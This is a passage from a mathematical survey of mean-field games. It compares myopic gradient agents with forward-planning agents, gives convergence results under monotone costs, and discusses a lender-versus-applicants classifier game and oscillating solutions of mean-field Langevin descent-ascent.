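The myopic gradient agent can overreact or underreact, depending on the ratio of q to α. When q is above α, it stays closer to the target than the planner but uses too much effort. When q is below α, it corrects its errors too weakly and stays farther from the target than the planner.

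That ratio depends on the unit of time. If the numbers above are in hours, the gradient agent's feedback is 4 per hour. In minutes, the same costs become q = 4/60 and α = 60. The gradient agent's feedback is then 1/900 per minute, or 1/15 per hour, while the planner's is still 2 per hour. So setting α = 1 is a real assumption about behaviour, because it fixes how long agents expect to benefit from a move. The best length for this problem is √(α/q), or half an hour.

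### Populations at rest

Barker and colleagues compare the two models in their stationary states, with α = 1. For planners, such a state describes a very long game away from its beginning and end. The value equation becomes

λ = Φ(x,m) − ½|∇w|² + σΔw,

where the constant λ is the long-run cost per unit of time. The density is proportional to exp(−w/σ), whereas under gradient dynamics it is proportional to exp(−Φ/σ).

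They prove that, under some technical conditions, each model has exactly one stationary state on a bounded region that agents cannot leave if Φ depends on the density at the agent's own position and never falls as that density rises. For gradient dynamics, the proof starts from m = exp(−Φ(x,m)/σ)/Z. At each x the right side does not rise with m, so exactly one density solves the equation for a given Z. The total mass falls as Z rises, so exactly one Z gives a total mass of 1. For planners, the proof substitutes exp(−w/σ)/Z for m in the value equation and shows that only one choice of λ and Z meets the remaining conditions.

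The theorem for planners requires less smoothness in Φ but a stronger congestion condition. A nearly empty place, wherever it is, must have a lower cost than any place would have if agents were evenly spread, and an extremely crowded place must have a higher cost.

Their solvable example is on the whole line, with a cost equivalent to Φ = ½qx² + ln m. Both stationary densities are normal with mean 0. Under gradient dynamics the variance is (1 + σ)/q, and for planners it is [1 + √(1 + 4qσ²)]/(2q). Without noise both equal 1/q. With σ = 1 they can differ widely:

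| q | Variance, gradient | Variance, planners | Extra average cost under gradient dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 18.2 | 10 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.96 |

Gradient dynamics gives a narrower density than planning when q exceeds 1 + 1/σ, and a wider one when q is smaller. Barker and colleagues explain the narrower density by saying that myopic agents do not foresee the congestion that their own movement towards the centre will cause, but their limit for weak potentials implies the wider one. The tracking problem accounts for both cases, because a gradient agent's response to the private cost grows in proportion to q, while a planner's grows only as √q.

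They compare densities rather than costs because their value function is centred on zero, so it isn't comparable with Φ. The last column of the table instead gives the average of Φ + ½|u|² over each population. In this game, the planners' variance also gives the lowest such average of any normal density, because a congestion cost of ln m makes the harm an agent does to others the same everywhere. Planners in other congestion games may not do as well.

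In their simulations, replacing ln m with m¹⁰ flattens the peak in both models. They also try 1/(m_max − m), which keeps the density below a cap m_max. Lowering the cap flattens the peak further, and the gradient density changes more than the planners'. When the cap is very high, congestion has little effect and the game reduces to the tracking problem. In that limit, Barker and colleagues report that the gradient variance is half the planners' variance, but substituting into their equations gives a ratio of 1/√q.

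The models differ most on landscapes with two valleys of different widths. With equally deep valleys and logarithmic congestion, gradient dynamics gives the same density at the bottom of each, because the density at a point depends only on the cost there. Planners are denser in the wider valley. Barker and colleagues attribute this to the greater effort of leaving a wide valley to find a less crowded place. Another possible reason, based on the tracking problem, is that a planner's cost of staying near the bottom against noise, σ√q, is higher in a narrow valley because its sides are steeper.

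If one valley is deep and narrow and the other shallow and wide, both populations favour the deep one when noise is weak, but with stronger noise they can favour different valleys. Suppose, ignoring congestion, that the deep valley has a lowest cost of −1 and q = 16, and the shallow one has a lowest cost of 0 and q = 1. At σ = ½, a planner's cost per unit of time is −1 + 2 = 1 in the deep valley and 0.5 in the shallow one, so planners prefer the shallow valley. Under gradient dynamics, the deep valley still holds almost twice as many agents as the shallow one.

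### How far ahead do people look?

Degond and colleagues find it "a bit unrealistic" that agents could optimise over a long horizon, like physical particles obeying a principle of least action. They accept that descent is suboptimal and offer receding-horizon control as a compromise. Barker argues that firms, drivers and pedestrians are more likely to choose a course for a short time, see what happens and choose again.

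The case against perfect foresight is strongest while the population is moving. Once the population is at rest, the correct forecast is that nothing will change, and the best plan is a fixed rule that an agent could learn from experience. In the tracking example, an agent who tries different values of g will find that 2 gives a lower cost than 4 without solving a value equation. Nagel's guessing games, in which the population was moving, suggest behavior between myopia and perfect foresight, since her players anticipated the fall in the mean but seldom reasoned more than two steps ahead.

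Part of the argument for descent is that it makes models simpler. Barker considers a model of two pedestrian groups who dislike crowds, and dislike the other group's presence to a different degree. Planning requires four coupled equations, two of which run backwards in time, while descent requires only two, both running forwards. This is a good reason to use gradient dynamics for a first calculation, but it isn't evidence about how pedestrians walk.

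As Δt → 0, the compromise becomes gradient dynamics, with no foresight. A finite window can do much better, and in the tracking example H = 0.5 comes within 4 per cent of the planner's cost. But if the agents also anticipate one another within the window, the compromise loses much of its convenience, because the modeller has to solve a small mean-field game each time the agents replan.

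## Large games without a potential: convergence from monotone costs

A population can settle at a Nash equilibrium even when its game has no potential. Let each agent choose a point x in the plane, with

Φ(x,m) = ½|x|² − c x·JM,

where M is the population's average action and J now stands for a quarter turn anticlockwise. In coordinates the second term is c(x₁M₂ − x₂M₁). If c is positive, agents want their second coordinate to have the same sign as the others' first, and their first to have the opposite sign to the others' second.

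There is no potential unless c = 0. If all the agents start at one point of the unit circle and move once round it together, anticlockwise, a potential would have to return to its starting value. But the slope ∇Φ = x − cJM has component −c in the direction of travel at every point, so the total change would be −2πc.

The velocity is −x + cJM, so dM/dt = −M + cJM. The mean turns about the origin at c radians per unit of time, while its distance from the origin and each agent's distance from the mean both shrink as e^(−t), so the whole population spirals into the origin. With c = 10, the mean completes a turn in 0.63 units of time, during which its distance from the origin nearly halves. Each agent's cost is lowest at cJM, so in a Nash equilibrium every agent chooses cJM and M = cJM. This holds only if M = 0, so the only Nash equilibrium has every agent at the origin.

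If agents jumped to their best reply instead, each round would multiply the mean's distance from the origin by |c|, so for c = 10 the mean would diverge. With gradient steps of length h, the mean converges only if h is below 2/(1 + c²), which is about 0.02 for c = 10.

### Two populations under the same noise

Pair the agents of two populations and write D = x − x' for the gap between partners. In this game,

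average of D·[∇Φ(x,m) − ∇Φ(x',m')] = average of |D|² − c D̄·JD̄,

where D̄ is the mean of D. The last term is zero, because a vector is perpendicular to its own quarter turn. Call a cost displacement monotone with constant ℓ if the left side is at least ℓ times the average of |D|² for every pairing. The rotating game has ℓ = 1, whatever c is.

A positive ℓ draws any two populations together, even with noise. Tangpi and Touzi prove this by giving partners the same random shocks. Start from the best pairing of the two populations and let

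dX = −∇Φ(X,m) dt + √(2σ) dW, dX' = −∇Φ(X',m') dt + √(2σ) dW.

Sharing W between partners changes neither population's density, since agents within each population still have independent noise. When we subtract the equations, the noise cancels. Writing E for the average over pairs,

d/dt E|X − X'|² = −2 E[(X − X')·(∇Φ(X,m) − ∇Φ(X',m'))] ≤ −2ℓ E|X − X'|².

The average squared distance therefore decays at least as fast as e^(−2ℓt). The Wasserstein distance can't exceed the root-mean-square distance under any pairing, so

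W2(m(t), m'(t)) ≤ e^(−ℓt) W2(m(0), m'(0)).

The original partners may not be the best match at later times, so the condition has to cover every pairing. There is therefore exactly one stationary density, and every population approaches it at rate ℓ or faster.

The inequality concerns averages, so a single agent can move away from the equilibrium for a while. In the rotating game, for example, an agent who starts at the origin leaves it immediately if M is not zero.

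Tangpi and Touzi point out that most earlier proofs of this kind required agents to influence one another only weakly. Here c can be as large as we like. (The rotating game breaks one of their technical conditions, because far from the origin a small shift in M can change costs by any amount, but the proof above doesn't use that condition.)

### From noisy densities to equilibria

Some of Tangpi and Touzi's results need no monotonicity. These results assume that costs vary smoothly and that the slope of the cost pushes agents far from the origin back toward it. Then a stationary density exists for every σ, these densities have at least one limit point as σ goes to zero, and every such limit point is a mean-field Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is not merely local, because a stationary density is proportional to exp(−Φ(x,m)/σ), which compares all actions however far apart they are.

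This method can prove that equilibria exist, but it doesn't show that a population will reach them. When the cost has two valleys, the time to reach the stationary density grows exponentially as the noise weakens. The limit may also be unstable: in the herding game, the uniform density is stationary at every noise level, but populations with weak noise move away from it.

If the cost is strictly monotone in either the Lasry–Lions or the displacement sense, there is only one equilibrium, and only one stationary density for each σ. For the Lasry–Lions condition the proof is short. A stationary density m minimises

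∫ Φ(x,m) μ(x) dx + σ ∫ μ ln μ dx

over all densities μ, with the m inside Φ held fixed. Suppose m' is another stationary density. Then m does at least as well as m' on the landscape of m, and m' does at least as well as m on the landscape of m'. Adding the two inequalities cancels the logarithms and leaves

∫ [Φ(x,m) − Φ(x,m')] (m − m')(dx) ≤ 0,

which strict monotonicity allows only if m = m'.

With a positive ℓ we can also say how far noise keeps the population from the equilibrium m*. Pair each noisy agent X with an agent x' from the equilibrium, who sits still because the slope there is zero. The noise no longer cancels. If actions have d dimensions, it adds 2dσ to the rate of change of the squared distance:

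d/dt E|X − x'|² ≤ −2ℓ E|X − x'|² + 2dσ.

Solving this gives

W2(m(t), m*)² ≤ e^(−2ℓt) W2(m(0), m*)² + (dσ/ℓ)(1 − e^(−2ℓt)).

In the long run the distance is at most √(dσ/ℓ), a bound that Tangpi and Touzi prove for the stationary density. The bound is exact for Φ = x²/2 on a line, where the stationary density is normal with variance σ and its distance from the equilibrium at 0 is √σ, and for the rotating game, where the distance is √(2σ). Reducing the distance by a factor of ten requires reducing the noise σ by a factor of a hundred.

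### Finite populations

An agent in a population of N responds to the agents actually present, and their distribution differs from the continuum density by a sampling error of order 1/√N. Run both systems with the same noise and let e be the root-mean-square gap between corresponding agents. If slopes depend smoothly enough on m, Tangpi and Touzi's argument gives

de/dt ≤ −ℓe + C/√N

for some constant C. Sampling errors keep pushing agents off course, but the contraction removes the effect of old ones. A gap that starts at zero therefore never exceeds C/(ℓ√N), no matter how long the game lasts.

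In the rotating game, the long-run gap is

2√(σ/N) · |c|/√(4 + c²),

which stays below 2√(σ/N) for every c. With 100 agents and σ = 0.01, that is 0.02. When ℓ = 0, errors can pile up instead, which is why the average drifts in a finite guessing game with k = 1.

Putting the pieces together, the density of one agent's action in the N-agent game is within

C e^(−ℓt) + √(dσ/ℓ) + C/√N

of the equilibrium, again for some constant C. At a fixed noise level, more time and more agents can't remove the middle term.

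Tangpi and Touzi also go from the continuum back to the finite game, this time without assuming monotonicity. If N agents draw their actions independently from an equilibrium density, the amount any of them can gain by deviating tends to zero as N grows. In the repulsion game, for example, if 100 agents each pick an end of the interval by tossing a coin, a typical outcome is a 45/55 split, and an agent at the crowded end could gain about 0.1 by switching.

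### Why the rates need convex costs

The quadratic games showed that neither monotonicity condition implies the other, because a private cost V(x) drops out of the Lasry–Lions condition but its curvature enters the displacement condition.

A Lasry–Lions monotone cost that is also convex in the agent's own action does satisfy the displacement condition, and a short proof gives the constant. Suppose that Φ(·,m) has curvature at least ℓ for every m. Then

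∇Φ(x,m)·(x − x') ≥ Φ(x,m) − Φ(x',m) + ½ℓ|x − x'|²,

and likewise, at x' on the landscape of m',

∇Φ(x',m')·(x' − x) ≥ Φ(x',m') − Φ(x,m') + ½ℓ|x − x'|².

Add the two lines and average over pairs. The left side becomes the quantity in the displacement condition, and the right side becomes

∫ [Φ(x,m) − Φ(x,m')] (m − m')(dx) + ℓ · (average of |x − x'|²).

If the cost is Lasry–Lions monotone, the integral is at least zero, so the cost is displacement monotone with constant ℓ.

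There is no way round the convexity. Take two populations that differ only in that a tiny fraction of agents is at x in one and at x' in the other. The two landscapes are then almost the same, and the displacement condition reduces to

(x − x')·[∇Φ(x,m) − ∇Φ(x',m)] ≥ ℓ|x − x'|²,

which says that the landscape has curvature at least ℓ.

This is the main restriction on Tangpi and Touzi's quantitative results. They cover no game in which an agent can face two valleys, and they also leave out some well-behaved games. If ℓ is positive, each landscape has a single lowest point, so everyone takes the same action at equilibrium. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the commuters, who spread out over more than two hours, although they still converge because their game has a potential.

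Tangpi and Touzi don't find the restriction surprising, since most games with non-convex costs have no equilibrium in which each player uses a single action. They leave open whether the method extends to equilibria in which players randomise. For non-convex costs, the equilibrium is still unique under strict Lasry–Lions monotonicity, but agents can get stuck before reaching it, as they do in the two-valley game with congestion.

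### When only the time average settles

In the borderline case ℓ = 0, the dynamics can cycle forever. Awi, Hynd and Mawi (2020), in *Continuous time approximation of Nash equilibria*, study N players who each descend their own cost f_j. They assume the finite-player form of displacement monotonicity with ℓ = 0.

In the simplest example, two players choose x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, with costs x₁x₂ and −x₁x₂. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), but a pair that starts within distance 1 of it circles it forever at a constant distance. A pair that starts in a corner slides along an edge of the square until it reaches the unit circle, then follows the circle. The average position over time still tends to (0, 0).

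Awi and colleagues prove a general version: under convexity and continuity conditions, if a monotone game has an equilibrium, the time average converges to one. To see why an average should work, let A(z) be the list of slopes of the players' own costs at z. For any fixed z, monotonicity gives

d/dt ½|u − z|² = −A(u)·(u − z) ≤ −A(z)·(u − z),

where u(t) is the list of actions at time t. Integrating and dividing by t, with ū for the time average, we get

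A(z)·(ū − z) ≤ |u(0) − z|² / (2t).

So any limit of ū satisfies A(z)·(ū − z) ≤ 0 for every z. Choosing z very close to ū shows that no player can gain by a small change of action at ū, and convexity extends this to changes of any size.

*Evolution of mixed strategies in monotone games* (2022) applies the same approach to players who choose probabilities over a finite list of actions. A player's expected cost is linear in their own probabilities, so it has no curvature and ℓ can't be positive, which makes averaging much more useful.

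It is mainly useful for computing an equilibrium, though. The players in the circling example never get closer to equilibrium than where they started, and each player's cost keeps rising and falling. Adding ½x_j² to each player's cost makes ℓ = 1 and turns the circles into inward spirals.

### Several groups

Real populations contain groups with different aims, such as buyers and sellers. Conger, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Multispecies Flows*, let an agent in group i have a cost Φᵢ that depends on the densities m₁, …, mₙ of all n groups. Their condition is that

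Σᵢ average of (xᵢ − xᵢ')·[∇Φᵢ(xᵢ,m) − ∇Φᵢ(xᵢ',m')] ≥ λ Σᵢ W2(mᵢ,mᵢ')²,

where m now stands for all the densities together and the averages use the best pairing within each group. Since other pairings don't matter, the condition allows for random noise and for the kind of congestion the commuters face.

If λ is positive and some regularity assumptions hold, the groups have exactly one joint stationary state and approach it at rate λ. If each Φᵢ is also the derivative, with respect to mᵢ, of some function Fᵢ of all the densities, then this state is the unique Nash equilibrium among the groups, meaning that no group could lower its Fᵢ by rearranging its own members. Even if no common potential falls along the way, the average squared speed of the agents falls at least as fast as e^(−2λt), provided velocities vary smoothly enough.

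Convexity within each group is necessary here too, but it isn't sufficient. Take two groups on a line, with costs

Φ₁ = ½x² + aM₂x and Φ₂ = ½x² + bM₁x,

where M₁ and M₂ are the groups' means. Both costs have curvature 1, but the constant in the condition is λ = 1 − ½|a + b|.

| a | b | λ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −1 | each group chases twice the other's mean, and both usually run off to infinity |
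| 10 | −10 | 1 | the means spiral in to 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | both groups still converge to 0 |

Opposed influences cancel, however strong they are. The last row shows that the condition isn't necessary for convergence. Group 2 ignores group 1 and moves toward 0, and group 1 eventually follows. Monotonicity fails because the groups can first move further from equilibrium. If M₁ starts at 0 and M₂ at 1, M₁ falls to about −1.5 before returning to 0.

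For more general pairwise costs between groups, Conger and colleagues give a test that ignores the signs of the influences. With two groups, let c₁ and c₂ be the least curvatures of their costs, and let α₁₂ and α₂₁ bound how strongly each group's slopes respond to the other's movements. If both curvatures are positive, it is enough that

√(c₁c₂) > ½(α₁₂ + α₂₁).

This is easy to check but wasteful, since it would reject the second row of the table.

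Noise may help when a cost is convex but flat near its minimum, because it keeps agents in regions where the cost has some curvature. Conger and colleagues simulated two groups with fourth-power private costs and opposed influences. Stronger influences made the groups oscillate faster but barely changed how quickly the oscillations died out.

### A population and its classifier

Machine learning has an example with two such opposed sides. A lender trains a classifier, a rule that approves or rejects loan applicants based on their features. Some ineligible applicants alter their features to get approved, the lender retrains the classifier on the new data, and the applicants adapt again. In *Coupled Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Min-Max and Cooperative Games*, Conger, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) model this as a game between a density m of ineligible applicants with features x and a classifier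 with parameters θ. In the model, eligible applicants don't alter their features.

Let f(x,θ) be the classifier's loss from an ineligible applicant at x, for example the probability of approving the application. The classifier performs gradient descent on its total loss, which also includes its errors on eligible applicants and a penalty for extreme parameters. Ineligible applicants perform gradient ascent on f, with noise of strength σ. Their cost also includes the term −σ ln m₀(x), where m₀ is a reference density, often the one they started from. This term is larger for combinations of features that are rare under m₀. The model can also include an interaction cost between applicants.

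Since f is a loss to one side and a gain to the other, the cross-effects cancel and only each side's own curvature counts. Both sides converge to the unique Nash equilibrium at rate

min{σs − Λ, L},

provided this is positive and the interaction cost is convex. Here s is the least curvature of −ln m₀, Λ is the greatest curvature of f in x, and L is the least curvature of the classifier's total loss in θ.

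The first term is hard to make positive because approval probabilities usually follow an S-shaped curve, which bends upwards in its lower half and so makes Λ positive. For a logistic curve of steepness 2, Λ is about 0.38. If m₀ is normal with variance 10, then s = 0.1, and the theorem requires σ to be above 3.8. Noise this strong would on its own spread applicants with a standard deviation of nearly 3 in one unit of time.

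Conger and colleagues also treat the cases where one side reacts instantly. If the lender always has the best classifier for the current applicants, the applicants climb a single function of m, so in effect they have a potential again. They converge at rate σs − Λ. If the applicants react instantly, the classifier descends a single function of θ, at rate L. Both theorems still require σs − Λ and L to be positive, along with further assumptions.

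Conger and colleagues also ran simulations that go beyond what their theorems cover. In one, based on real loan data, 1,000 ineligible applicants could alter two of their eleven features, age and the number of serious late payments. The applicants took 500 steps for each step of the classifier. Conger and colleagues compared applicants who always repelled one another with applicants who repelled at close range and attracted at a distance. The classifier's overall accuracy was about the same in both cases, so a lender who monitored only accuracy would have missed that the errors fell on different people. Of the ineligible applicants it had wrongly approved at the start, the classifier still approved 80 per cent when applicants always repelled one another and 91 per cent when they attracted at a distance.

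The 2025 paper adds a second bank. Honest and fraudulent applicants choose between the two banks, which both keep retraining. This four-sided game isn't monotone, but it converged in simulation. The fraudulent applicants split into two clusters only when they repelled one another at close range.

Another simulation in the 2024 paper compared plain gradient descent with a more elaborate training method, which perturbs the classifier, records how the applicants' average features respond, and fits a straight line to the responses. The elaborate method did worse because part of the population split off into a second peak, which barely changed the average. With gradient descent, both sides' losses settled at a rate of about 0.19, although the formula for the guaranteed rate gives −0.48. Conger and colleagues explain that the formula uses the worst curvature found anywhere, and the applicants need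 not be concentrated there.

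## Two populations with opposed interests: cycles that noise does not remove

The theorem about the lender and the loan applicants, whose interests were opposed, required enough curvature in both sides' costs. Without that curvature, two opposed populations can cycle forever, even when both move with noise.

Let the agents of one population choose x and those of the other choose y, with densities m₁ and m₂. When x meets y, the first agent pays f(x,y) and the second receives it. Averaged over opponents, their costs are

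Φ₁(x,m₂) = ∫ f(x,y) m₂(y) dy and Φ₂(y,m₁) = −∫ f(x,y) m₁(x) dx.

Every agent descends its own cost with noise of strength σ. The first population therefore descends the average payoff ∬ f m₁m₂, and the second ascends it. Machine-learning researchers call these dynamics mean-field Langevin descent–ascent and study them partly because the two networks in a generative adversarial network have similarly opposed objectives.

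The simplest example is f = xy on the whole line, which gives the two sides the same costs as the circling players of Awi and colleagues. The two means, M₁ and M₂, obey

dM₁/dt = −M₂ and dM₂/dt = M₁.

The point (M₁, M₂) therefore circles the origin forever, once every 2π units of time. As in the quadratic games, noise leaves the equations for the means unchanged and only spreads each population out.

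The noisy game has no stationary density on an unbounded line, so it isn't a fair test of whether noise removes cycles. Adding private costs of ½x² and ½y² would create a stationary density, but it would also turn the circles into inward spirals, as it did for the two players. The harder case is a game that has an equilibrium but lacks convexity.

### Why noise seemed likely to help

On a torus, where agents can't drift away, the noisy game has exactly one stationary pair of densities for every smooth f, as Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues (2020) proved in *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games*. The pair is a saddle point of

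F(m₁,m₂) = ∬ f m₁m₂ + σ ∫ m₁ ln m₁ − σ ∫ m₂ ln m₂,

meaning that no change of m₁ lowers F and no change of m₂ raises it. As in other noisy games, it is a Nash equilibrium of the effective costs.

There can't be two such pairs, because a zero-sum game is Lasry–Lions monotone. For any two pairs (m₁,m₂) and (m₁',m₂'), the first population contributes ∬ f (m₁ − m₁')(m₂ − m₂') to the Lasry–Lions sum and the second contributes minus the same amount, so the sum is zero, the smallest value monotonicity allows. By the argument used earlier for a single population, two different stationary pairs would make the sum strictly negative, because noise gives each landscape only one best density.

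Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also proved that if the densities converge, they converge to this equilibrium pair.

If one population stays fixed, the other faces a fixed landscape and approaches its stationary density exponentially. On a torus, the rate has a positive lower bound that doesn't depend on which density is fixed, because the height of the landscape varies by at most the range of f. When both populations move at once, they still converge if the noise strength σ is above some constant multiple of the steepest slope of f.

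In *Open problem*, Wang and Chizat (2024) asked whether the densities converge for every smooth f and every positive σ when both populations move at the same speed. If not, they asked whether the densities at least converge from starting points near the equilibrium, and how fast. They knew of finite-dimensional problems in which each side would converge quickly on its own, but the two together seemed not to settle in simulations.

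### A game with a limit cycle

The answer to the first question is no. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, use the payoff

f(x,y) = αxy − x²/2 + x⁴/12 + y²/2 − y⁴/12, with α ≥ 1.

Each population has a private cost with two minima, at −√3 and √3, separated by a barrier of height ¾ at 0. The term αxy tilts each population's cost in proportion to the other population's mean.

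Start without noise, with each population concentrated at a single action. Then

dx/dt = −αy + x − x³/3 and dy/dt = αx + y − y³/3.

Let r be the distance of (x,y) from the origin. The terms in α cancel from the equation for r², because one side's loss is the other's gain:

d(r²)/dt = 2r² − (2/3)(x⁴ + y⁴).

Since x⁴ + y⁴ always lies between r⁴/2 and r⁴, the distance r grows whenever r is below √3 and shrinks whenever r is above √6. Near the origin, both populations move down off their hilltops, and far out, the fourth-power costs pull them back. Every path that doesn't start at the origin ends up in the ring between these two radii.

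The coupling turns the populations around the ring. If θ is the angle of (x,y),

dθ/dt = α + (r²/12) sin 4θ.

Inside the ring the last term is at most ½ in size, so the motion never stops or reverses. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a path in the plane that stays in a bounded region with no resting points must approach a closed cycle. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien show that there is only one such cycle. The motion shrinks areas within the ring, so every cycle there is stable, but two stable cycles would need an unstable one between them.

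The period lies between 2π/(α + ½) and 2π/(α − ½), so it is about 2π/α when the coupling is strong. The radius r then hardly changes during a turn, so we can replace x⁴ + y⁴ by its average around a circle, ¾r⁴. This makes d(r²)/dt about 2r² − r⁴/2, which is zero at r = 2, so the cycle approaches a circle of radius 2 as α grows.

With α = 10, a cycle takes about 0.63 units of time. The tilt is so strong that each population's cost function has a single minimum about 98 per cent of the time, and that minimum swings between roughly −4.2 and 4.2. The agents follow a quarter of a cycle behind and reach only −2 and 2 before the minimum moves away again.

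### Why small noise leaves the cycle in place

The equilibrium of the noisy game looks nothing like this. Changing the signs of both x and y leaves f unchanged, so the mirror image of the equilibrium is also an equilibrium. As there is only one, it must be its own mirror image, and both means are zero. The tilts then vanish, and both densities are proportional to

exp((x²/2 − x⁴/12)/σ)

for every α. When noise is weak, about half of each population sits near −√3 and half near √3.

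To get there from the cycle, each population would have to split between the two valleys. Whether it does so depends on V, the variance of actions within a population. All the agents in a population feel the same tilt, so strong coupling moves them together without separating them. Averaging over a fast turn, with the same V in both populations and r now the distance of (M₁, M₂) from the origin, gives

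dr/dt ≈ r(1 − V − r²/4),

and, while V is small,

dV/dt ≈ 2(1 − r²/2)V + 2σ.

At r = 2 the second equation becomes dV/dt ≈ −2V + 2σ, so V settles near σ. Agents spread apart while their population's mean is between −1 and 1, where the landscape curves downward, but that is only a third of each turn. For the rest of the turn the landscape curves upward and the agents move back together. With σ = 0.01, the group's standard deviation settles at about 0.1, and the group keeps circling.

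If both populations start near the equilibrium instead, V is close to 3. The bracket in the equation for r is then negative, and any small displacement of the means dies out. So when coupling is strong and noise is weak, the same game has two stable long-run outcomes, and the agents' starting positions determine which one occurs.

Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien prove the part about the cycle. For any δ between 0 and 1, if α is large enough and σ small enough, and all agents start at one point of the noiseless cycle, then at every later time their mean squared distance from a point moving round that cycle is at most δ. Their proof takes one turn of the cycle at a time. A turn lasts only about 2π/α, so the variance can at most double during it, and by the end the net gathering effect has brought the variance back below its starting bound. The same bound therefore holds at the start of every turn,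 so errors can't accumulate. The theorem also holds if the agents start slightly scattered.

Averaging the density over time would not recover the equilibrium either, although it did for the convex games of Awi and colleagues. For large α and small σ, the variance of the time-averaged density is about 2, while that of the equilibrium density is nearly 3.

The theorem gives no numerical thresholds for α and σ, but simulations suggest that the coupling need not be very strong. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien ran 500 agents on each side with α = 1.5, starting them in loose clouds around −0.2 and 0.4. With σ = 0.25, the means and variances settled into a regular oscillation close to the noiseless cycle. With σ = 0.5, the means and variances became constant, and pairs of agents plotted in the plane formed four clumps, as expected when each population splits between two valleys. The runs lasted 20 units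 of time, only about three to six turns, so only the theorem shows that a cycle can last forever.

Wang and Chizat had asked about a torus, but this game takes place on the line. Seo, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent—ascent and associated particle system*, adapt the game to the torus by replacing x with L sin(x/L) and y with L sin(y/L), for a large L. The payoff is then periodic and almost unchanged in the region where the cycle lies.

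### Starting near the equilibrium

In February 2026, two groups independently showed that the answer to the second question is yes. Seo and colleagues prove that for every twice continuously differentiable f on a torus, populations converge exponentially to the equilibrium if they start close enough to it in Wasserstein distance.

The reason is a hidden convexity. Consider a game on the line, keep m₂ at its equilibrium density, and shift each agent in the first population from x to x + h(x). To second order, F changes by half of

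∫ (σh'² + Φ₁''h²) m₁ dx.

On a hilltop Φ₁'' is negative, so this could apparently be negative too. But at equilibrium m₁ is proportional to exp(−Φ₁/σ), and integration by parts turns the expression into

σ ∫ (h' − hΦ₁'/σ)² m₁ dx,

which can't be. Hills do no harm here because few agents stand on them. Seo and colleagues show that the corresponding quantity on a torus is at least λ times the average of |h|², for some positive λ, and that almost the same bound holds near the equilibrium. There, F is displacement convex in m₁ and displacement concave in m₂, even if f is neither convex nor concave. The interaction between the populations cancels, as it does in monotone games, so the Wasserstein distance to the equilibrium shrinks at any rate below λ.

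This λ is the rate at which the slower of the two populations would relax if both landscapes were fixed in their equilibrium form. In the cycling game with σ = 0.1, agents have to cross a hill of height ¾ to correct an uneven split between the valleys, so λ is only about 0.00024. The theory guarantees convergence, but only over thousands of units of time.

Wang and Chizat (2026), in *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, obtain the same rate by a different method and give a starting error small enough to guarantee it. They measure error by the chi-squared divergence, which is the mean square of the relative error in the density. Let K be the largest value of the mixed second derivative of f, which is α in the cycling game. If the root-mean-square relative error, combined over both populations, is at most ελ/(2K), it decays at a rate of at least (1 − ε)λ, up to a constant factor.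 For α = 10, σ = 0.1 and ε = ½, the starting error must be at most six parts in a million for this guarantee to apply. This condition is sufficient for convergence, but the equation for r suggests that the populations converge from a far larger region.

A finite group of agents has no density, so its chi-squared divergence from the equilibrium is always infinite. Seo and colleagues therefore use Wasserstein distance, which can be small for a finite group, to extend their result to N agents on each side. If the agents start near the equilibrium, their expected distance from it falls exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on N, to a sampling error that shrinks as a power of N. This holds up to times of order e^(θN) for some positive θ. Eventually, random fluctuations move any finite group away from the equilibrium. When the game also has a stable cycle, nobody knows what share of its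 time a finite population spends near the equilibrium and what share near the cycle.

Exponential convergence also depends on the equilibrium having thin enough tails. An and Wang (2026), in *Local Algebraic Stability of Wasserstein Gradient Descent-Ascent and Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, study games on unbounded spaces where private costs rise so slowly that they are nearly flat far from the origin. Suppose actions are points on a line and private costs grow like 7σ ln|x|, so that equilibrium densities fall off like |x|^(−7). Then, for suitable starts near the equilibrium, the squared error decays at least almost as fast as t^(−2). But for any late time t, there is a suitable start from which the squared error is still at least of order t^(−3), so no single exponential bound holds for all suitable starts.

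### Best responses instead of small steps

Changing how agents adjust can restore convergence from every starting point. The clearest case is the best-response flow, in which agents revise at unit rate and choose a new action by the logit rule:

dm₁/dt = m̂₁ − m₁ and dm₂/dt = m̂₂ − m₂.

Here m̂₁ is proportional to exp(−Φ₁(·,m₂)/σ), the best density against m₂ once noise is counted, and m̂₂ is the best density against m₁. Define the gap

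E = F(m₁,m̂₂) − F(m̂₁,m₂).

It is the total that the two populations could gain if each switched to its best density while the other stayed put, and it is zero only at the equilibrium. F is convex in m₁ under mixing, so the first term changes at a rate of at most F(m̂₁,m̂₂) − F(m₁,m̂₂). F is concave in m₂ under mixing, so the second term changes at a rate of at least F(m̂₁,m̂₂) − F(m̂₁,m₂). Subtracting gives

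dE/dt ≤ F(m̂₁,m₂) − F(m₁,m̂₂) = −E.

The gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t) for every payoff and every noise level, including those for which gradient agents cycle. The proof uses only convexity under mixing, which is enough when agents jump to new actions but not when they follow the gradient. The drawback, as before, is that agents must know the cost of every action.

### Two speeds

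Gradient agents can imitate best responses if one population moves much faster than the other. In the limit, the fast population is always at m̂₂, and the slow one descends F(m₁,m̂₂), which depends only on m₁. This function is a potential for the slow population and is convex under mixing. Seo and colleagues credit Ma and Ying with proving global convergence in this limit. Lu showed in 2023 that the dynamics also converge at a finite ratio of speeds if the ratio is large or small enough. *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics* (An and Lu, 2025) widened the range of ratios for which convergence is guaranteed.

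Without noise, giving the two populations different speeds does not stop the cycling in the game f = xy, but only turns the circles into ellipses. The method works because noise brings the fast population to its best response, so the slow population must move slowly enough for this to happen. In the cycling game with σ = 0.1, rebalancing the population between two equally deep valleys takes about 4,000 units of time, so the ratio of speeds may have to be of a similar size.

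The agents still need only their local slopes, but the two sides must move at very different speeds, and how different depends on f and σ, which neither side can observe. Such a gap in speed is plausible where one side is already slow for other reasons, such as a lender who retrains its model once a year. It is less plausible between two similar groups, because they would first have to agree on which one moves slowly.

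### Averaged gradients

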